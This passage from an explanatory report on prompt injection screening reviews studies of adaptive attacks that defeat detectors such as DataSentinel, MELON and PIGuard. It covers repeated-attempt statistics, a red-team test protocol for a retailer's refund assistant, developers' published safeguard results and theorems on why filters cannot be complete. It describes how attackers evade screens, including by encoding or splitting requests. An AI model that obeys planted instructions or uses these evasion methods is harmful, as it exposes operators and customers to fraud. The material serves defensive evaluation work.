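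The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, show how badly a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a screen, so every configuration would have scored perfectly on a test that used only that attack. But the search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios with no screen, 75 per cent with Prompt Guard and 49 per cent with PIGuard.

DataSentinel's secret is the random string that its detector model has to repeat. Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel with two simple tasks, judging the mood of a text and recognising spam. The user asked the assistant to do one, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning got past DataSentinel in every case, and the assistant then did the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The attacking model's training score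 depended partly on how readily the detector repeated its string. An outsider could measure this only with a copy of the detector.

The attacking model did poorly at first. Midway through its training it found a few texts that partly worked, then improved quickly. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped before that point and reported that DataSentinel was robust.

The secret part of MELON is the neutral request in its second run. Fixed attacks almost never succeeded in its developers' tests. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, however, the adaptive search succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95 per cent with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped only a little.

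The human competitors and the search program attacked the same target in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted a scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

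Nasr and colleagues still see detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because they are relatively easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results for PIGuard support the claim about blocking attacks, since it reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 30 per cent to zero. The results for Prompt Guard and Model Armor support it much less, since each reduced the rate by only a few percentage points.

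Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar pattern in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50 per cent. Their agents ran on small, older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The result for perplexity filters is still informative. These filters normally catch text optimised by a program, but when Zhan and colleagues included the filter in the optimisation, the resulting texts still had a high success rate.

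### Whether the attackers were realistic

The search program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which few real attackers do. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the adversary in the study by Nasr and colleagues "largely theoretical".

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. A defence may still rely on attacks needing more computation than current technology can deliver, as encryption does. But Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

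That is a good reason not to call these detectors secure. An operator also has to consider how much effort an attack takes, because few people would spend two days of expert work on a $60 refund. The measured effort was low. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 20 to 46 attempts, depending on the screen. A seller who can attach a letter to every late order could make that many attempts in a few weeks.

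Anyone can get this kind of access to Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard or PIGuard by downloading the model and reading its scores on their own computer, where the retailer's logs won't record the attempts. Model Armor is not available to download.

The human results weaken the objection further. The competitors didn't know which model they were attacking, and nobody told them a defence might be in place. But they had one advantage over most outsiders, because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

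Someone always succeeded in the end, but a screen could make success much rarer. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1 per cent of the competitors' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. An attacker who needs about 250 attempts instead of nine may give up or be noticed before succeeding.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same critics, gives the attacker only an outsider's access. The attacker can put text somewhere the agent will read it, and can see only whether the attack succeeded. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact request or which defence is in use, and revises the text with an ordinary language model over a few rounds. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

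This is far below the 71 per cent that Nasr and colleagues measured for PIGuard, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so the attacker's access may explain only part of the difference. The dishonest seller is in much the same position as the attacker in *AutoDojo*, since he can't see the detector's score but can tell which customers stopped asking for replacement toasters.

These experiments tested screens without any staff to respond to alerts. In operation, failed attempts can trigger an alert, and the retailer may hold the seller's payments before a letter gets through. The results therefore probably overstate the danger from someone who has to experiment on the live system, but not from someone who perfects the attack on a copy.

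Ma and colleagues found that some defences still gave protection against adaptive attackers, especially those that restrict what an agent may do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) reports a result consistent with this finding but says that it does not establish it.

### Success over repeated attempts

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

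P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a detector misses one attack in ten, this formula gives an attacker a 52 per cent chance of getting past it within seven attempts. Under the same assumptions, the attacker would set off an average of nine alarms before the first miss, which is some comfort to the operator.

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how far the formula can be trusted. The security company Gray Swan attacked the model with prompt injections and measured how often at least one attempt succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100.

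| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Two groups of scenarios | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100. The formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, but some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to the hard ones.

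The third column shows how strong this effect can be if each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. One attempt then succeeds in 0.63 × 7.5 = 4.7 per cent of cases on average, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit three results, so the match doesn't prove that the scenarios divide this way. But whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts.

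Attempts can also resemble one another. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Gray Swan chose attacks from a large pool because those attacks had worked on several models. If two attacks in the pool use the same trick, a model that resists one will probably resist the other, so the second attempt adds little information.

Scenarios in which all 100 attempts failed aren't necessarily safe. The pool was fixed, and Anthropic expects determined attackers to do better if they have time to work on a model's specific weaknesses. The formula doesn't account for attackers whose chance of success rises as they learn from failures. The attack on DataSentinel is an extreme case, because its early success rate would have been almost useless for predicting its later one.

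Learning doesn't always outweigh the differences between scenarios. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 on programming tasks with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. With extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 0.3 per cent for one attempt and 10 per cent for 200 attempts, compared with the 45 per cent the formula predicts for 200.

The newer Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern at lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with the 3 per cent the formula gives. An operator therefore can't calculate the risk from many attempts using the rate for one, and has to measure it over repeated attempts.

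### Many successful attacks, few techniques

Thousands of successful attacks in a test may all exploit the same few weaknesses. He and colleagues studied this problem in a common method of strengthening agents, in which developers run an automated attacker, keep all the texts that work and train the agent to resist them.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each program's working attacks, and tested both copies with three attack methods they had kept out of training.

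The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most effective of the three attack methods succeeded on 47.5 per cent of tasks against it and 27.5 per cent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings.

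The evidence is weaker than the size of the collections suggests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the final test had only 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. The largest difference was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other two settings where the larger collection did worse, the counts were 8 against 6 and 11 against 10, so most of the evidence comes from a single comparison.

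He and colleagues think the programs reused a few successful techniques on task after task. Both programs have measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. Two attacks can share hardly any words and still rely on the same trick, particularly if they mention different names and account numbers.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked without the details of the task. They grouped the descriptions into techniques, then checked how well these techniques covered attacks from another source. For both programs, coverage stopped improving early in the run, although the collections continued to grow. This fits the explanation, but a language model graded the coverage, and He and colleagues describe the link to weaker defences only as likely.

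Duplicates can also distort a detector's test results. Suppose the retailer's detector catches all 300 attacks in a test. If the attacks were independent samples, the retailer could be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses no more than 1 per cent of such attacks. But if the set contains 30 versions of each of ten techniques, the retailer has tested only ten techniques, and at the same confidence level the detector could miss up to 26 per cent of techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, therefore reports the variety of techniques alongside the success rate.

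### A test protocol for an operator

The retailer doesn't need a laboratory to apply these lessons. It could organise a test as follows.

1. Write down the attacker's goals and the evidence that would show success. For the assistant, the goals might be a refund without a return, another customer's address, a false helpline number in an answer, and a false note in memory. Each goal combined with a channel and a customer's request makes one scenario. Some requests should be vague, because Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and leaves the decision to the content.
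2. Build a copy of the whole system with invented customers and no real money. Use the thresholds planned for operation, and measure the false positive rate at the same time.
3. Give the testers a description of the detectors and the limits on each tool. A second group without this information can show how much protection depends on secrecy.
4. Fix the budget before starting. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so 200 per scenario is a reasonable minimum for a program. Several separate runs are better than one long one, because results vary considerably between runs.
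5. Have people attack the system as well as programs, and record how much time they spend.
6. Check the grading by hand.
7. Group the successful attacks by technique before counting them.
8. Report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, the number of scenarios, and how many alerts the attackers raised before they succeeded.

For the fifth step, large organisations can hold public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one that Gray Swan ran for indirect injections. Their paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The retailer could start with the staff who built the screen. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defences, because developers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. Outside testers should follow, since the builders may miss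 the same things in testing that they missed in the design.

The same people should attack the system with the screen on and with it off, for about the same length of time. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, submissions succeeded more often against an agent with Prompt Guard than against the same agent without it, for five of six models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8 per cent with Prompt Guard and 9.3 per cent without it. The competitors who attempted the two versions probably differed in skill and effort, since it is hard to see how a detector could help attackers.

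Grades need checking because an automated attacker can score well without achieving the real goal. Nasr and colleagues found that their programs sometimes did this, so they verified every successful attack by hand. Their competition also used human judges for appeals, since even its automatic check of the agent's actions sometimes failed. The retailer should grade from the refund service's records wherever possible. If a language model has to judge whether an answer contains false advice, staff should read every success it reports and a sample of the failures. Anthropic accepts some false alarms from the model that grades its browser tests because that model rarely misses a successful attack. An operator can correct false alarms by reading the reported successes, but will find a missed success only if it is in the sample of failures.

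Suppose the retailer tests 12 scenarios with 100 attempts each, and the testers succeed in three scenarios, after 8, 31 and 77 attempts. The success rate is zero after one attempt, 8 per cent after ten and 25 per cent after 100. With so few scenarios, the true rate for 100 attempts could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 57 per cent, so the retailer will learn more from the three successful attacks than from the rate.

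If the first 76 attempts in one scenario raised 60 alerts, staff would probably have stopped a real attacker long before the 77th. The attack that succeeded on the eighth attempt is more worrying, especially if none of the first seven raised an alert. The retailer might respond by requiring staff approval for refunds that follow an attachment, and then retest that scenario.

Even if the testers had found nothing, the retailer couldn't claim the screen was secure. Nasr and colleagues stress that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Testers can only show that they tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed, so anyone who reports zero successes should always state who tried, what they knew and how long they had.

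The retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools, a detector or a threshold. Rerunning a fixed list of attacks that succeeded before shows whether an update has reopened a known vulnerability. But a detector trained on those attacks may catch them and little else, so the retailer should also search for new attacks after each repair, preferably with some new testers.

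Changes in the business can matter as much as changes in the software. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 92 per cent of attacks in texts about programming but flagged 25 per cent of harmless legal texts. If the retailer starts selling extended warranties and its customers begin to attach contracts, it will have to measure false alarms and missed attacks again.

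## What screening adds in deployed agents: measured results

A retailer that builds its assistant on another company's model can also look at the developer's tests. Large developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. A low attack success rate there may mean that the model ignores injections, that safeguards stop them, or that the attacks were weak. To measure what the safeguards add, testers have to run the same attacks on the same model with the safeguards on and off.

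VentureBeat compared three developers' reports in early 2026 and found that only Anthropic had published prompt injection results with and without screening. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products, often with tools from Gray Swan.

### Browser tests from November 2025

Anthropic tested an extension that lets Claude operate the Chrome browser. An automated attacker combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rate is the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded, and each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

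Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate was 7.6 per cent with the safeguards from the extension's first release and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The first safeguards may have added no protection for this model, because the difference between 8.0 and 7.6 per cent is about ten attacks in 2,500 and could easily be due to chance.

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by 80 to 86 per cent on each of the four models tested. Changing the model had a smaller effect. Sonnet 4.5 alone had a rate of 13.8 per cent. Switching to Opus 4.5 reduced that by a factor of 1.7, and adding the improved safeguards reduced it by a further factor of 5.7.

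These safeguards had two parts. Classifiers scanned all untrusted content for commands, including those in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flagged something, the second part changed how the model behaved. Anthropic had improved both, so the results don't show which improvement mattered more. The company called an attack success rate of 1 per cent a meaningful risk.

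### Results from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 per cent of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14. With so few scenarios, a difference of three could be due to chance.

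For Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic hired professional attackers to prepare 129 web environments and made ten attempts in each. Safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent, as the press reported and the system card confirms. The share of environments where at least one of the ten attempts succeeded fell from 62.8 to 3.9 per cent, or from 81 environments to five. With safeguards on, the rate per environment is about eight times the rate per attempt, so readers who confuse the two can badly misjudge the risk.

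The table adds results for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Arrows run from the rate without safeguards to the rate with them. All the Claude results from 2026 are for models using extended thinking, a setting in which they reason at length before they act.

| Model and setting | Who ran the test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
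|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Anthropic | 100 | Improved classifiers | 8.0% → 1.4% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Anthropic | 200 | Not specified | 17.8% without | 78.6% → 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Anthropic | 10 | Product safeguards, May 2026 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | Anthropic | 10 | Auto mode | 3.7% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, computer use | Gray Swan's Shade | 200 | Probes | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
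| Opus 5, coding, July | Gray Swan's Shade | 200 | Probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | Gray Swan's Shade | 200 | Probes | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | Anthropic | 10 | Auto mode | 2.6% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | Gray Swan's Shade | 200 | Probes | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, July | Gray Swan | 15 | None against injection | 0.2% without | 2.0% without |
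| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan | 15 | OpenAI's, switched on | Not given | 8.5% with |

The table leaves out the newer Opus 5.5 because Chen and colleagues measured only the model's own behaviour, not the effect of Anthropic's safeguards.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connected services, where a higher score is better, and that Google published no rate for Gemini 3. Meta tested its protective software on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, rather than on an agent in one of its products. A classifier and an auditing model together cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent.

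### What the safeguards consist of

Anthropic's main safeguard in 2026 is a set of probes like those it uses against misuse. The probes inspect tool results and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that checks the agent's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones.

The zeros in the browser tests therefore don't measure input screening alone. An attack may have got past the probes and then failed because the second classifier blocked the action. The coding and computer-use tests measure screening better because they used only the probes.

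In coding, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two thirds with the July attacker and by four fifths with the stronger one. They made little difference in computer use. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that they reduced the success rate from 7.1 to 5.1 per cent, but the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded rose from seven to eight of 14. The company attributes the increase to a scenario where one attempt in 200 succeeded with the probes on and none succeeded without them. A computer-use agent reads screenshots, which may be harder to screen than text.

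Even when screening greatly reduces the success rate of each attempt, a persistent attacker can still succeed in every scenario. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, both with and without probes. At the average success rates, an attacker would need five or six attempts with probes and about one without.

The tables in the system cards show how many attacks the safeguards stopped but not how many harmless pages they flagged, so an operator can't calculate the safeguards' precision. With the probes on, 2.1 per cent of coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.4 per cent against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted the higher rate because it considered Opus 4.8 a better compromise between robustness and false positives.

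VentureBeat points out that the 0.5 per cent rate for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's finished products, and that a company using the model through the API doesn't get those products' safeguards. If the retailer builds its assistant through the API, it should start from the rates without safeguards and test whatever detectors it adds.

### A misuse classifier that sends work to a weaker model

Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, sends requests flagged for cybersecurity misuse to a weaker model, in this case Opus 4.8. In injection tests with the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, including every request in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

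By switching flagged requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, the misuse classifier had apparently made the agent more vulnerable to prompt injection. However, planted text that resembles hacking is more likely to trigger the classifier, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have contained attacks that were easier to resist. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the switch made almost no difference. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled.

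The effect in coding is large enough that an operator should test any backup model too. The retailer might send flagged messages to a less capable model that can't discuss dangerous subjects, but if that model can also issue refunds, it has to resist injections just as well as the main one.

### How much the model contributes

Without safeguards, the share of successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios was 50.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 40.0 per cent for Opus 4.7, 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.9 per cent for Sonnet 5. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced the share by a factor of 8.5, while adding the May 2026 safeguards to Opus 4.8 reduced it by a factor of about 60 on the same attacks.

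Newer models don't always do better. The rate was 5.9 per cent for Mythos Preview, an early model with restricted access, but 29.7 per cent for the later Mythos 5. The ranking also depends on the setting. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the browser, where Opus 4.7 was at a disadvantage because the attackers had developed their attacks against it. But in coding, the rate of successful attempts rose from 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.7 to 7.0 per cent for Opus 4.8, and in computer use it rose from 0.5 to 7.1 per cent.

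In the stronger coding test, 19.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 without probes, only slightly more than against Opus 5 with probes. Adding probes to Sonnet 5 reduced the rate only to 15.8 per cent. For an operator choosing between these two models, the choice of model would affect the success rate about as much as adding probes.

Some of the difference between models comes from training against injections. Anthropic trains its models on simulated web pages that contain planted commands and rewards them for refusing to comply. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Comparing two released models can't isolate the effect of this training, because the models also differ in many other ways. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, suggests that the model became easier to hijack because Anthropic had removed some of this training to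 avoid dishonesty. That is a guess, although it would fit the results. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an injection less often, which suggests that a model can also become too prone to this error.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark lets buyers compare models from different developers. The company built it from attacks people submitted to its public competitions, keeping those that worked on many models and removing duplicates. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing data, deleting files or making payments, in coding, computer use and other tasks that involve tools. The main result is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds.

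The version of the benchmark that Anthropic used in July had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The rate was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic reported rates of 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 and 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled although the model was the same, probably because of the new attacks. In the September run, some requests also went to an older model, which may have contributed to the increase.

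Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was computer use, where the rate was 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and zero in the other tasks with tools. An operator should therefore look for the rate in the setting closest to its own. The retailer's assistant reads text and calls an order system, so the results for tools are more relevant to the retailer than the overall average.

On an almost identical set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra even though Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on and the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection. But models that took part in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because people wrote attacks specifically for them, and Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparisons.

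The figure for Astra doesn't show how much OpenAI's safeguards add, because there is no comparable figure without them. OpenAI's internal test has the same limitation. In that test, Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of indirect injections and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. The test uses attacks from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

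### What a zero can prove

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If each of n independent scenarios has a probability p of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a zero at least 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 129, the true rate could be anywhere between zero and about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 110 scenarios in the September test, the upper limit is 2.7 per cent.

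The test can't distinguish between low attack success rates that would matter a great deal in practice. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, 88 per cent of such tests would record no successes, and at 1 per cent, 27 per cent would. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success. If the true rate were at the upper limit of 2.3 per cent, an attacker who planted injections in 100 different situations would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

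The ten attempts in each scenario share the same page and task, so they aren't independent. Using all 1,290 attempts as n would therefore give a limit that is too low, 0.23 per cent. For the same reason, it would be wrong to add up the zeros for several models that faced the same attacks.

The zero is even weaker evidence about the safeguards themselves. Without them, Opus 5 resisted every attempt in 118 of the 129 scenarios, so the safeguards were tested in only 11. They stopped the attacks in all 11, but the same formula with n = 11 shows that they could still miss up to 24 per cent of the scenarios in which the model fails. Weaker models provide better evidence. Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios on its own and in none with auto mode, which puts the limit at about 4 per cent.

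A result of zero successful attacks may also not hold when someone repeats the test. In May, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in the 129 scenarios with safeguards on and extended thinking off. In July, it repeated this test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, and found a successful attack in one scenario. The difference is well within chance, but it shows that the first result was not proof of immunity.

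These limits apply only to attacks like those tested. People had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so the zero doesn't show how well auto mode would resist attackers who adapt to it.

### Nearly solved, or an outgrown test

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, though the article notes that the zero result requires auto mode. Browser tests provide good evidence for that optimism. In both sets of tests, auto mode reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack to one or none for every model, including models that failed more than half the scenarios on their own. The incoming and outgoing checks also examine different material, so text that misleads one may not get past the other. Anthropic reviewed the browser attacks that still succeeded in September, nearly all of them without safeguards, and rated them all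 low severity.

The history of the tests supports the other interpretation. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero on Anthropic's previous browser test. The company then hired people to find new attacks in more complex environments, and the rate without safeguards was 31.5 per cent. In coding, the Shade attacker at first found no successful attacks on Anthropic's recent models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Anthropic has also retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its attacks had become too simple to distinguish between new models.

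The sharpest reversal was for Opus 5 in coding. In July, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards. In September, Anthropic repeated the test with the same attacker, but some requests went to Opus 4.8, and the rate was 2.7 per cent. The stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised it to 90.9 per cent. Most of the increase therefore came from the stronger attacker, and nobody could have predicted it from the July results.

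But Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive model of an attacker and regards the result as a stress test. The test also left out the classifier that checks outgoing actions, which is now on by default in Claude Code. The 18.2 per cent with probes may therefore overstate the risk for Claude Code users.

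Schneier on Security takes a position between the two, arguing that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The browser results fit this view if "specific cases" means specific attacks as well as specific settings. A better test would let skilled people attack auto mode directly for several weeks. In May, Anthropic paid people to attack its models for one week, but with the extra safeguards switched off. In July, it was preparing another such contest for Opus 5, which will help settle the question only if the safeguards are on.

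## Why screening cannot be complete and what to put behind it

Screens have improved quickly, but there are good arguments that none will ever catch every attack. Some of these arguments apply only to certain kinds of screen, and none makes screening pointless. An operator still needs other measures to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

### The same words from different people

The toaster letter contains an instruction to refund the customer in full and waive the return. The assistant would be right to follow it if the retailer's returns department had written it, but coming from a seller who wants to avoid paying for a replacement, it is an attack. A detector that receives only the text has to give both letters the same label. If 30 per cent of the letters with this instruction are attacks, the detector can either miss all of them or flag them together with the harmless 70 per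 cent. More training can't help, because the information needed to distinguish the two cases isn't in the text.

This argument is sound, but it applies only to detectors that judge text alone. The software can also give a detector the letter's channel, its sender and the customer's request. If these show that a seller wrote the letter and that the customer asked only about delivery, there is good reason to flag the refund.

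Some cases remain unclear even with this context. If a customer tells the assistant to do whatever the seller's letter asks, nothing in the conversation shows whether she would want a refund instead of a toaster. Knowing the sender and channel also doesn't show whether a claim of a missing parcel is false.

### A screen that understands less than the model

Operators usually want a screen that needs far less computation than the assistant, which normally means a smaller model. A smaller model handles fewer languages and codes and follows shorter chains of reasoning. When only the assistant can work out what a text means, the screen has to judge a text it can't interpret. Scattered requests got past Anthropic's first input classifier in this way.

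A screen can reject any input it can't interpret. The retailer would lose little by rejecting encoded attachments, since customers have no reason to send them. But this works only on text that looks unreadable, so it misses requests hidden in ordinary prose.

The argument does not apply directly to Anthropic's probe, which uses the assistant's own activations, or to its exchange classifier, which also evaluates the answer. The systems built on them still missed some attacks.

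The operator could also use a screen as capable as the assistant. That roughly doubles the computation, and the screen may then be vulnerable to the same injections.

### What the theorems prove

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge what a text means rather than look for fixed patterns. Their first result concerns prompts and answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Therefore, no filter can correctly sort all programs into malicious and harmless ones.

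The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not strictly apply to real computers, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is also hard in practice. The theorem also rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A filter that rejects all programs misses no malicious ones, and a shop can use it because its customers don't need to submit programs, but a programming assistant has to accept them.

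Their second result concerns filters that check a model's answers, and it holds for texts of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting of its answer that a user describes, such as a cipher.
- The user may know how to reverse the rewriting, while the filter does not.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after rewriting if the reader can recover the original.

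Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of up to n tokens and P the set of texts the filter permits. Under these assumptions,

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The filter must block everything or permit everything, because any harmless answer could be a coded version of a forbidden one.

Checking only the answer cannot guarantee that it contains no hidden message. The third assumption is very strict, though, because it forbids a text if anyone might have the key, however unlikely that is. Glukhov and colleagues also say they have no such proof for input filters, and that their result does not cover methods that combine inputs and outputs. An exchange classifier checks both together, so it may detect the user's instructions for the code.

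Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can get around any filter that checks each text separately by splitting a forbidden task into parts, much as the attackers did in the espionage campaign of 2025. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, which limits who can do it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a source of hostile prompts for it, such that no input filter much faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the harmless ones. This formalizes the argument about screens that use little compute.

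The proof assumes that the filter's developers can query the model but that the filter does not have full access to the model's internals in operation. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long computation of predictable length to solve, even with many processors. Cryptographers consider their existence plausible but have not proved it.

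A similar theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters that use more computation than the model. It applies only to harms that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly, such as the distant consequences of a business plan.

These theorems prove only that such a model exists, and the retailer's assistant may not be one. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. One example is not enough to establish how often this happens.

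Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorems support this if "safe" means a guarantee that holds for every model and every attack. An operator still has to measure how many real attacks a particular filter stops, because the theorems don't cover that. But they give buyers a reason to distrust any supplier who promises complete protection from an external filter. David C likewise warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and prefers suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

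### What an incomplete screen is worth

Security measures rarely have to be complete. Shops lock their doors even though burglars can break windows, and banks use fraud detection even though some fraud gets past it. Screening is useful if it makes attacks unprofitable, or if failed attempts help staff identify the attacker.

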